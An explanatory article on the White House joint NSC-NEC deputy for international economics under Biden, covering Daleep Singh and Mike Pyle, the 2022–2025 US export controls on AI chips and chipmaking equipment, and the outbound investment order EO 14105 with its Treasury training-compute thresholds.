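# The joint NSC-NEC deputy for international economics and US controls on chips and AI investment

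## The post, its powers and the people who held it

The deputy national security adviser for international economics is the White House official who coordinates American policy on issues that are both economic and strategic, such as sanctions, supply chains and trade in sensitive technology. Under President Joe Biden, the same person was also a deputy director of the National Economic Council (NEC), and was therefore a joint deputy of the NEC and the National Security Council, or "dual-hatted" in Washington jargon. Two men held the post between February 2021 and January 2025. Daleep Singh served twice, with Mike Pyle in between. During those years, the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, beginning with a rule issued in October 2022, and moved to restrict American investment in Chinese technology companies with Executive Order 14105 of August 2023.

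The chip rule is an export control, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to a given country, buyer or use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export controls and decides on licences. The Treasury runs the outbound investment rules, which ban some investments by US persons in foreign companies working on listed technologies and require investors to notify the government of others. Neither BIS nor the Treasury reports to the joint deputy.

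### Two councils and a ladder of committees

Congress created the National Security Council (NSC) in 1947 to advise the president on coordinating domestic, foreign and military policies that affect national security. Its members by law are the president, the vice president and the secretaries of state, defense, energy and the treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), and the president has the final say. People also use "NSC" loosely to mean the staff under the national security adviser or the whole system of meetings that the staff runs (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

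The National Economic Council (NEC) is younger and much smaller. Bill Clinton set it up by executive order in 1993 to give economic policy the kind of forum that the NSC provided for security. Bledsoe and Mayer (2024) report in *The National Economic Council* that most former directors see the job chiefly as that of an "honest broker", who makes sure the president hears every side. When Robert Rubin, the first director, disagreed with Labor Secretary Robert Reich, he took Reich along to the briefing so that Clinton could hear Reich's view directly.

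In *The Foreign Economic Bureaucracy*, the political scientist I. M. Destler (2010) attributes the existence of a second council largely to trade. American trade, measured as the average of imports and exports, rose from about 5 percent of domestic goods production in 1950 to 29 percent in 2000. Producers had tolerated an economic policy that served diplomacy as long as it hardly affected them. When it began to affect them more, Congress and the domestic agencies wanted a say in it, and a set of economic offices grew up that judged foreign questions by their effect on the American economy.

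If someone proposes barring sales of a powerful AI chip to China, NSC staff will tend to ask first whether the chip could help design weapons or run surveillance, and whether a civilian customer would pass it to the army. NEC staff will tend to look first at the revenue the seller would lose, and at whether a foreign rival could take the market permanently. Officials who agree on the goal can still disagree about the ban, because its economic and security effects are linked. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so a ban that costs them enough could weaken the technological lead it was supposed to protect. But a sale that earns money this year could help a Chinese competitor take the market later.

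Biden's National Security Memorandum 2, signed in February 2021, kept earlier administrations' structure for handling disputes of this kind, as Bellinger (2021) observed in *National Security Memorandum 2*. Interagency policy committees consider a dispute first. If they cannot settle it, it goes to the Deputies Committee, made up of the departments' second-ranking officials, then to the Principals Committee of cabinet members, and finally to the president. The NEC has its own principals and deputies committees. In *National Economic Council*, a guide written for the incoming Obama administration, Sarah Rosen Wartell (2008) wrote that the paper sent to the president should give background, a set of options with the arguments for and against each, and every agency's recommendation with brief reasons. A cabinet secretary who still objected could ask to attach a dissent.

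### What the joint deputy does

In 2021 the joint deputy reported to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Brian Deese, the NEC director. *Daleep Singh*, the official biography from Singh's second term, published by the think tank Bruegel, says he coordinated policy on global growth, supply chains, innovation, digitization, financial stability, anti-corruption, climate finance and economic statecraft (the use of economic penalties or inducements for a geopolitical aim). Export controls and outbound investment fit under economic statecraft, but the biography mentions neither by name. *Mike Pyle*, a profile by Macro Advisory Partners, a firm Pyle later advised, comes a little closer to the subject, saying that he led NSC work on trade and investment, including "the growing role of technology in economic and national security policy".

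The joint deputy is also the president's sherpa, the personal representative who negotiates the agenda and text of a G7 or G20 summit with the other leaders' representatives. (The G7 is made up of seven rich democracies; the G20 is wider and includes China.) The work takes up a good deal of the year and involves a lot of travel. In January 2022 Singh went to Kinshasa to discuss climate, COVID-19 and supply chains, and then to Berlin for the first sherpa meeting of Germany's G7 presidency (White House, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Emily Horne on Senior Administration Official Travel*, 2022). Two months later he went to New Delhi, where he met Piyush Goyal, India's commerce minister and G20 sherpa, and explained the aims and mechanics of American sanctions on Russia to Indian officials (White House, *Readout of Senior Administration Travel to India*, 2022). The trip suggests that the sherpa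 role helps with sanctions work, because the summit negotiator already knows the people whose cooperation the sanctions need.

The joint deputy cannot issue rules. The NEC develops policy, and the relevant agency carries it out once the president's team has adopted it. Project 2025's *Mandate for Leadership*, a conservative plan for the next Republican administration, describes this division. BIS therefore issues the chip controls, and the Treasury runs the investment programme. The joint deputy has to exert influence earlier, by calling the meeting, deciding who attends, choosing which options go into the memorandum, and finding terms that Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense can all accept.

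White House staff can achieve a lot by preventing bad decisions. Francis Bator, who handled foreign economic policy on Lyndon Johnson's NSC staff, gave an example at a 1999 gathering of former officials (transcript in Daalder and Destler 2000, *International Economic Policymaking and the National Security Council*). He thought that if the White House had let the Treasury alone deal with the balance of payments in the late 1960s, the country would probably have taxed tourists, damaged a major round of trade talks and pulled two divisions out of Germany. Bowman Cutter, who oversaw international economics in Clinton's White House, agreed that the staff's achievement is often to stop something from happening.

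Such a claim is hard to check because a measure that was never adopted leaves few traces, and a rule carries the name of the agency that issued it. Bator and Cutter were also describing their own work. A holder's title shows that he was in a position to shape a policy, but showing that he did requires further evidence, such as a memorandum, a colleague's account or a negotiation he led.

### Who held both titles before 2021

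In Johnson's White House, Bator handled foreign economics as a deputy national security adviser, but the NEC did not yet exist. Under Clinton, the NSC and NEC shared a staff for international economics. Wartell recounts that George W. Bush made the dual role explicit by giving the NEC's international deputy a second title, deputy national security adviser. Bush wanted to be sure that "the economic people don't run off with foreign policy and vice versa".

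Press reports in 2021 traced Singh's arrangement only as far back as Barack Obama's presidency. The Bond Buyer's *Biden taps New York Fed market chief as national security deputy*, a Bloomberg News article, described it as a return to the structure of 2009, when Michael Froman, later US Trade Representative, was a deputy on both the NSC and the NEC. There is less evidence that Obama's next two deputies, Caroline Atkinson and Adewale "Wally" Adeyemo, formally held both titles. Atkinson represented Obama at the G7 and G20 and worked on sanctions and on economic talks with China, and Adeyemo succeeded her. The White House's *Statement by the President on the Selection of Adewale Adeyemo* (2015) uses only the national security title for each of them. However, a short announcement may have left out the other title, and Bloomberg described Adeyemo's role as similar to Singh's.

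In Donald Trump's first term, the titles linked the post to the NEC rather than the NSC. In 2017 the White House made Kenneth Juster a deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director of the NEC covering international economics, and the president's sherpa. Everett Eissenstat succeeded him that June with the same titles, and Clete Willems followed. The White House did not call any of the three a deputy national security adviser in its announcements, but the work still involved both councils. According to the White House, the national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, and the NEC director, Gary Cohn, announced Eissenstat's appointment together, and Willems came to the job from the NSC staff. Froman is the only one of these six predecessors whose joint appointment is plainly on record.

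### Singh, Pyle and Singh again

Biden chose Singh in February 2021. Singh had traded at Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund Element Capital before joining Obama's Treasury, where he rose to acting assistant secretary. He then ran the markets group at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and implemented most of the Fed's pandemic emergency lending. The Bond Buyer reported that the White House said the double appointment would "break down silos". Sullivan gave Singh the task of refocusing international economic policy "on the needs of working Americans". China was not the stated reason for the appointment, and the closest reference to it was Deese's remark that he would work with Singh on cross-cutting issues, "including climate, tech, and trade".

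At least two senior directors worked in the same field as Singh. Peter Harrell became the NSC's senior director for international economics and competitiveness, and Deese named him alongside Singh as a partner on those issues. Jennifer Harris became senior director for international economics and labor. She came from the Hewlett Foundation, where she ran a programme that sought a replacement for neoliberalism, the market-first outlook that had guided much American economic policy since the 1980s. Because of this overlap, we cannot safely attribute everything the office produced to the joint deputy.

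Accounts of Singh's first departure differ by some weeks. Shalal (2022), in the June Reuters report *U.S.'s Russia sanctions architect Singh departs as Ukraine war drags on*, says he left in April 2022. But on 26 April the Washington Examiner's *Top Biden aide working on Russia sanctions to take leave of absence* (2022) reported that his leave, for family reasons, would start "next month". American Kahani's *Former Deputy National Security Advisor Daleep Singh Named Chief Global Economist* also gives May. The reports made at the time deserve more weight, and they put the end of his active service in the last days of April or in May. The leave became a departure in June, when he joined the asset manager PGIM Fixed Income as chief global economist.

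Pyle took over on an acting basis. In late June the White House would not tell Reuters whether he would keep the job, but he did. He had trained as a lawyer, clerked for the judge Merrick Garland, worked on the eurozone crisis and relations with China in Obama's White House and Treasury, and become chief investment strategist at BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. He entered the Biden administration as Vice President Kamala Harris's chief economic adviser.

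Axios' *Scoop* (2024) first reported on 15 February 2024 that Singh would return. Pyle was to leave at the end of that month, according to The American Bazaar, which relayed the Axios report. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The International Side of Industrial Policy* (2024), an event page with Singh's biography, also dates Singh's return to February. Singh stayed until the administration ended on 20 January 2025. Pyle therefore held the post for about 22 months, from spring 2022 to the end of February 2024, a period that includes both the October 2022 chip rule and the August 2023 investment order. Singh is much better known than Pyle because he was the public face of the Russia sanctions, but he was at PGIM when the rule and the order came out.

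### Whether one person should hold both jobs

The argument for a joint deputy is that someone below the president should have to face both sides of a trade-off. In 1994 the United States came close to war with North Korea while Clinton's economic team was pressing Japan, the ally it would have needed, over trade. Henry Nau, who had served on Ronald Reagan's NSC staff, cited this at the 1999 gathering as a clear failure to coordinate two policies. Cutter replied that officials had discussed the connection for a couple of hours a day for a year. He thought neither council could take over international economics entirely, because it has both security and domestic consequences. But Cutter already had a staff that served both councils, and Nau still thought the policies were uncoordinated. A joint post guarantees that officials will discuss a conflict, but they may still fail to resolve it.

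Cutter also said that sharing the staff made it "an orphan within the NSC", whose other staff treated it as an outsider and made its logistics miserable. The NSC was much larger, with about 140 people by his count, against some eighteen professionals at the NEC. Wartell wrote that the NEC depends on openness among the agencies, while security officials share information only with those who need it.

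She thought the NSC, the larger body, had prevailed under Bush. The joint deputy had his offices there and worked mostly within it. She advised Obama to appoint a deputy who would operate through the NEC, so that American companies, workers and consumers would get more weight. Project 2025 made a similar recommendation from the opposite end of politics. It warned that a jointly appointed deputy "could end up serving two different interests" and said the NEC should coordinate all international economic policy.

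The joint post weakens accountability. If a control on chips turns out too loose, or needlessly expensive, the national security adviser and the NEC director can each say that the deputy was working for the other. Moving the whole subject to the NEC would make it clearer whom to blame, but the deputy would no longer have to weigh the security case against the cost, and the dispute would move up to the two bosses. Wartell's warning about drift is harder to dismiss because it rests on something she saw happen. But it concerned Bush's White House, and the location of an official's office is weak evidence of what he argued for in meetings.

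## How the chip export controls were made, 2021 to January 2025

Work on the chip controls began before Biden took office. During the transition, members of the incoming team were told to start on export controls for chipmaking machines, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Most of the people who took up the task had already argued for something like it. Jason Matheny had been the first director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank where Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan also worked. Chris McGuire had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created. By 2021 all five were in the administration, and Chhabra ran the NSC's new directorate for technology and national security.

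At first the team concentrated on chipmaking tools. A factory that makes advanced chips needs equipment from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies, and Khan had argued in 2020 that controlling it would keep China "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (2025) describes how the team's aims widened in 2021. Without the tools, China could not build a rival to Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, but Chinese AI developers could still buy Nvidia's chips. Some officials thought AI might soon give one country a large military and economic lead, and that a powerful AI system might help build an even more powerful one. Others had a more familiar worry about weapons, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer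 that worked on hypersonic missiles.

The Principals Committee approved an internal technology strategy paper by the summer of 2021, and a plan for the first controls was ready late that year, according to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace history of Biden's China policy (2026), for which Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former officials. The Wire China reports that Biden himself gave his approval in early 2022. Singh was joint deputy throughout this period. Biden seems to have set the direction but left much of the detail open, because Chhabra and Matheny were still gathering support that spring. Over breakfast, they told Alan Estevez, the new head of BIS, that they were planning something big and would need his help.

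### The argument over how far to go

Nearly everyone involved agreed that there should be some controls. The Carnegie Endowment lists the NSC staff, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department as favoring stricter controls, and Commerce, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury as favoring looser ones. The Treasury objected most loudly. Its secretary, Janet Yellen, and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and thought it better to keep it dependent on American technology for longer. They argued that a ban would push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States would then lose leverage as well as sales.

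This was close to what Khan had wanted in 2020, when he hoped to keep China buying foreign chips. The NSC staff now thought that China's dependence on them would not last. They argued that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace foreign chips and software, so continued sales would only help the Chinese army and state hackers build better AI in the meantime. They also had research from CSET and the AI commission suggesting that China would struggle to make chipmaking equipment, which relied on American technology. The two camps therefore disagreed about how quickly China could do without American suppliers. Nobody could check in 2022 which forecast was right, and Biden sided with the NSC staff.

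Adeyemo had held the international economics post at Obama's NSC, so doing that job did not reliably lead an official to favour controls. The Carnegie Endowment's account does not place the NEC on either side of the dispute, and neither that account nor WIRED's describes what Singh or Pyle argued.

Commerce and the White House also disagreed about the list. Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce wanted a more tailored approach. He said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but were moving in the same direction. Biden's instructions could have supported either of them. Former officials told The Wire China that he urged his team to "use a scalpel" on the controls, but told them to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more broadly.

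The debate and heavy lobbying by chip companies slowed the decision and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, made the rollout more cautious. Officials settled on updating the controls each year as chips improved.

### From the Nvidia letter to the October rule

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, although they were not a direct response to it. Nvidia was also about to begin full production of its most powerful chip, the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could get it. On 26 August the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H100 or the older A100 to China or Russia. The public learned of restrictions on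 Nvidia and its rival AMD on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. By then Pyle had replaced Singh.

On 16 September, Sullivan said the United States had tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of China in technologies such as semiconductors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". One reason was that a developer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Even two generations behind, China might assemble enough computing power to train an advanced AI model, if it could pay the extra cost and supply the extra electricity.

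He used his better-known phrase, "small yard, high fence", in another speech on 13 October, six days after the rule. It meant strict controls on a small set of technologies, with other trade left open. The phrase had appeal for an administration divided between security and commerce, but it did not specify which technologies to control. One former senior official told the Carnegie Endowment that it meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration". It also fits awkwardly with the September speech, because if the goal is the largest possible lead, there is always a case for controlling the next most advanced chip as well.

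BIS issued the rule on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called it "the most expansive export control action in decades".

### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set two tests for chips, and a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met both. The first measured processing power by multiplying how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. The second measured how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, with a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, so slow connections between them can delay the whole system.

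The rule added certain advanced chipmaking equipment to the control list. It also required a licence for any item subject to American export law, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it would help make chips at a Chinese factory that produced advanced chips. A similar restriction covered items for Chinese supercomputers.

The controls applied to people as well as goods. American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to ship or service equipment that would help China to make advanced chips, even if American export law did not cover the equipment itself, as with some foreign-made machines. Earlier restrictions of this kind generally applied only when the person knew that the work served a weapons programme or another prohibited use. BIS argued that China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the army made this too hard to know. The provision is formally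 a licence requirement, although people often call it a ban, and BIS presumes that it will refuse most applications.

The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose a company outside the United States designs an AI chip and has TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, make it for a customer in China. Even though the chip never enters the United States, it needs an American licence if it meets the performance limits, the exporter knows it is going to China, and it was made with particular American software or technology. The last condition also covers chips from a factory whose major equipment is itself a product of American technology. This condition excludes very little, because all high-end chips have some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability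 to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips*, a legal commentary published by Cambridge University Press.

In 2019 the Trump administration put the Chinese technology company Huawei on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop them. Estevez told WIRED that the Biden administration "started using it like candy." The 2022 rule applied it to advanced chips for anyone in China, to supercomputers, and to a wider range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

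BIS allowed some exceptions. It promised to review applications to export tools to Chinese factories case by case if the factory's owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. A temporary licence, valid until 7 April 2023, let many foreign companies continue assembling and testing restricted chips in China for customers elsewhere.

Companies could comment only after the rule was published. The law let BIS skip the usual advance notice and, as a result, the analysis of effects on small businesses that normally accompanies a new regulation. The agency did consult its technical advisory committees. It later defended its haste in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), saying that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. Before imposing the rule, the government probably weighed its cost mainly in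 the argument among departments, since there was so little formal procedure.

### The Dutch and Japanese agreement

The United States acted without the Netherlands and Japan, the two allies it most needed. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron make equipment that Chinese factories could buy in place of American machines. If they kept selling to China, American companies would lose revenue and China would modernise its factories anyway. Months of talks had produced no agreement by October 2022. "We were willing to go this alone as a down payment," Estevez said that month.

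In January 2023 Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts at Blair House, the US government's guest house. He gave them three arrows sewn onto cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about unity. By the end of the month, both countries had agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Their controls remained looser than the American ones, and the three governments still disagreed about which companies and tools to cover and whether their nationals could service machines in China.

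Japan chaired the G7 that year, so Pyle, as Biden's sherpa, would have dealt with its officials regularly. That gave him a chance to help, but The Wire China and WIRED both attribute the Blair House talks to Sullivan. They attribute later pressure on the allies to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Estevez.

### Why the A800 was legal in 2022 and banned in 2023

Nvidia responded to the new limits by designing chips for China that stayed within them. The A800 was a version of the A100 with a slower connection to other chips, at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to a November 2022 Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram the chip to go faster. But its processing power was above the limit of 4,800. Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical publisher, lists it at 312 trillion operations a second for 16-bit arithmetic, and multiplying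 312 by 16 gives 4,992.

| Measure | A800 | October 2022 limit | October 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing power (trillions of operations per second × bits) | 4,992 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Data transfer between chips | 400 GB/s | 600 GB/s | None |
| Licence needed for China? | | No: a chip had to reach both limits | Yes: processing power is enough |

In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer test, and Nvidia's unchanged A800 now needed a licence that BIS would normally refuse. BIS had concluded that chips like it could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", as Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explain in *A Bigger Yard, A Higher Fence* (2023).

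If BIS had only removed one test, the other would have been easy to get around. Nvidia could have sold China a chip that scored 4,700, just below the 4,800 limit, and Chinese companies could have bought more of them. BIS therefore added a lower limit of 1,600 for data-centre chips with a density of 5.92 or more, calculated by dividing the processing score by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres. Chips that meet both thresholds face the full licence requirement. For example, a chip that scores 2,400, half the main limit, on 400 square millimetres of circuitry has a density of 6 and is covered. The density test leaves out older chips that need more space and electricity for the same work. Sellers could still export some less dense data-centre chips and the most powerful gaming chips to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

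The revision also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mainly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. BIS would usually approve sales to these countries. Sales to subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence wherever the subsidiaries were.

Officials had argued for months about the new performance threshold. One person told The Wire China that Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and three other agencies overruled it. Four former officials confirmed the wider debate, but the detail about the chip comes only from that anonymous source. The proposal is consistent with Raimondo's later remark that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand", but she supported the wider country coverage and other parts of the tightening. Pyle was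 joint deputy during this dispute, but The Wire China's account does not give his position.

### The last rules, December 2024 and January 2025

Singh was back in the post when the administration issued its final controls. The December 2024 rule restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI processor with data. It also used the foreign direct product rule to control more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

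The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further. Officials worried that China was getting chips through countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported in December that the White House was considering caps on sales worldwide, with a focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. The final framework would have imposed restrictions and licensing requirements on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). One former official described the broader aim to the Carnegie Endowment as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". The Trump administration later rescinded the rule.

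The Bureau of Industry and Security published one more rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), on 16 January, four days before Biden left office. It followed reports that TSMC may have unknowingly made chips for Huawei.

### Who gets the credit

WIRED and The Wire China give most of the credit to Chhabra, Matheny, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire, with Sullivan backing them. Several former officials singled out Chhabra, who won the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. WIRED does not mention Singh, Pyle or their NSC colleague Peter Harrell.

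The clearest evidence that the joint deputy's office contributed is one sentence in the Carnegie Endowment's history, which says that McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's international economics team led the work of finding chokepoints in the chip supply chain and legal ways to control them. The NSC and NEC shared that team. The work seems likely to have come before the plan of late 2021, which would mean the team did it under Singh. It was useful because a control fails if China can buy the same thing elsewhere or if no law applies to the seller. But the sentence does not name Singh or Harrell, or show that their office chose the thresholds or pressed for the controls.

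Chhabra's directorate handled technology competition and was mainly responsible for chips. The international economics team handled sanctions, summits and the screening of foreign investment in the United States.

Singh's sanctions work overlapped with the chip plan at one point. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops gathering on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States should not use the foreign direct product rule against Russia, as it was preparing to do against China. Washington applied the rule to Russia immediately after the invasion. Singh was a leading architect of the Russia sanctions, so he very likely knew the rule well by then. But The Wire China attributes the idea of using it against Russia to Sullivan, and the plan to use it against China came first.

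All three histories depend heavily on interviews, which tend to favour the people who give them. The Carnegie Endowment thanks Chhabra, McGuire, Sullivan and Harrell for their support, but not Singh or Pyle, so the absence of Singh and Pyle from the story is weak evidence that they did little. Pyle's absence is still striking, because he was in post for the letter to Nvidia, the October 2022 rule, the Blair House agreement and the 2023 revision, yet neither WIRED nor the Carnegie Endowment's account of the chip controls attributes any specific act to him.

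## The outbound investment order and the law that followed it

After October 2022 a company needed a licence to send China an advanced AI chip or the machines to make one, but an American venture capital fund could still buy a stake in a Chinese company trying to design such a chip. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *Outbound Investment Controls*, that American capital might help China become so good at making these products that it no longer needed American ones, and the export controls would then have no effect.

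Officials worried more about the help that comes with American investment than about the money. A good venture capital firm introduces a start-up to engineers and customers, advises its managers, and makes other investors more willing to join. Export controls cover goods, software and technology, but not this kind of help. "Ultimately, China doesn't need our money," an official said on a White House call with reporters in August 2023, because the country exports more capital than it imports. The official believed China lacked the know-how.

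### Two years of drafting

The idea of screening outbound investment began in Congress in 2017, when Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, proposed that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign purchases of American companies, should also cover American investments abroad. *How to Curb Investments in Chinese Technology* (Velliet, 2023) recounts that industry and members of both parties objected, and Congress tightened export controls instead. A later bill, the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, was much broader. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that the categories in its 2021 version would have covered 43 percent of American direct investment in China over the previous twenty years. The bill's sponsors tried and failed to attach it to the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking.

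The White House had taken up outbound investment by July 2021, when Sullivan spoke of investments that could "circumvent the spirit of export controls". Singh was joint deputy at the time. By September 2022, Pyle had replaced him, and people familiar with the plan expected an executive order within weeks.

That month Peter Harrell, the NSC senior director, said the limits would apply "only to specific sectors with clear national security risks", according to *Tight focus is key as US hones policy* (Magnier, 2022). He was described as a White House "international economics adviser", which could also fit the joint deputy. Harrell ranked below the joint deputy but also had a joint appointment to the NEC, according to his introduction at an event recorded in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of International Economic Policy* (2023). A joint title is therefore not enough to identify the joint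 deputy.

The order slowed down after the October chip rule came out. Emily Benson of the think tank CSIS told Schneider and Hauser that the delay gave other officials, including Yellen, a chance to argue for a narrower measure. Semafor's *China investment limits are dividing the Biden administration* reported in December that the White House had drafted the plan and the Treasury was trying to cut it back. Paul Rosen, the assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, was meeting executives in New York and Boston. BlackRock, Pyle's former employer, was among the firms that spoke to officials, though Semafor does not connect Pyle with those conversations.

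In mid-December Sullivan met cabinet secretaries to discuss the draft, and Yellen asked for more time to work through its effects with allies. By January the order seemed likely to cover chips, quantum computing and AI, but not biotechnology or batteries, according to Axios.

Bade (2023) reported in Politico the next month that the administration had narrowed the plan further at the Treasury's request, so that investors would mostly have to notify the government and only investments in advanced chips would be banned. Bade also reported that the NSC's tougher version had lost momentum after Harrell left in the fall of 2022. An NSC spokesperson called the premise of the story false. The final order gives some support to both accounts. It left out biotechnology and clean energy, as Bade's sources expected, but it allowed bans in all three remaining sectors, so the Treasury seems to have shortened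 the list without reducing the order to a reporting requirement.

None of these accounts gives Pyle's position in the dispute. They do show Harrell, one rung below him, pressing for the stronger version.

### Pyle's work with the allies

Pyle's work abroad is better documented. A ban on American investors would achieve little if European or Japanese funds took their place, so the administration wanted its allies to consider similar limits. In March 2023 Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said they shared an interest in preventing their companies' capital and expertise from strengthening rivals' militaries.

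Before the G7 summit in Hiroshima that May, the leaders' representatives met in Japan with technology curbs on the agenda, according to Axios' *Inside Biden's push to keep tech secrets from China*. Axios does not name the representatives, but Pyle, as Biden's sherpa, was responsible for negotiating the agenda. At the summit, the leaders agreed that targeted controls on outbound investment might be an important addition to export controls and the screening of inbound investment. They did not commit to adopting any, and an official at a White House briefing in Hiroshima said each country would decide for itself.

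Pyle described this work in June 2023 at the Carnegie Endowment event, which Harrell moderated. He said that "much of the early part of this year" had gone into reaching alignment with the EU, the UK and the rest of the G7. Agreement with allies would make the restrictions more effective and longer-lasting. Asked about China policy, he said the order had not yet appeared because officials had to define the technologies and types of investment precisely and consult allies and industry. He did not mention any disagreement with the Treasury.

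On the White House call of 9 August, an official said that someone "over at the NSC" had driven a number of the conversations with allies. The transcript omits the man's name, but he was probably Pyle, because he went on to make the same argument Pyle had made in June, that the United States acts more effectively and durably alongside its allies.

This is firmer evidence than any available on Pyle and the chip controls, because a joint deputy is describing his own part in a policy. It shows that he won foreign support for the order and explained its design, but not that he chose the three sectors or argued for bans. Singh was out of government when Biden signed the order, but was back in the post when the Treasury published its draft regulations in June 2024 and its final rule that October.

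### What the order did

Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden 2023), declared a national emergency over China's progress in technologies useful to its army and intelligence services. The declaration let Biden use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which presidents can restrict dealings with foreigners to meet a threat from abroad, so he needed no new statute. A president has to renew such an emergency every year, and a successor could have ended this one, but Donald Trump's administration continued it in August 2025.

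The order covers semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. It told the Treasury, in consultation with Commerce, to write regulations requiring investors to report deals in these sectors that may contribute to the national security threat, and banning deals that pose a "particularly acute" threat. The order listed only one country, China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

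CFIUS examines foreign purchases case by case. The outbound programme has no such review, so investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is unrestricted, notifiable or banned. If they make a banned investment, the Treasury can force them to sell it and can refer possible crimes to the attorney general. The Treasury can also exempt a deal if doing so is in the national interest.

The order Biden signed gives the joint deputy no formal role. The Treasury must report to the president at least once a year on how well the restrictions work, through the national security adviser, who is one of the joint deputy's two bosses. The order does not mention the other boss, the NEC director, or the NEC itself. That fits the administration's insistence on the August call that this was "a national security action, not an economic one".

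### The final rule and its computing thresholds

The Treasury published a set of questions with the order, a full draft in June 2024 and the final rule on 28 October 2024. The rule took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Biden left office. It bans nearly all covered investments in quantum technology. For chips and AI, it bans some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others.

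For AI, the rules depend largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* bans covered investments in a Chinese developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The limit is ten times lower, at 10²⁴, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Investors must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing a deal if the model took more than 10²³ operations but not enough to trigger the ban.

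Suppose an American venture capital fund wants to pay $20 million for a tenth of a private company in Beijing that makes a general-purpose chatbot for civilian customers. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). The fund's obligations then depend on the size of the model and its training data:

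| The company's model | Estimated training compute | What the fund must do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² operations | Nothing |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | Notify the Treasury |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations | Abandon the deal |

A model's purpose can override these numbers. If the company built even the smallest model exclusively for the Chinese army, the fund could not invest. If the company intended the small model to control robots or test computer networks for weaknesses, the fund would have to notify the Treasury. The rule also covers facts that an investor had reason to know, so the fund could not avoid it by asking no questions.

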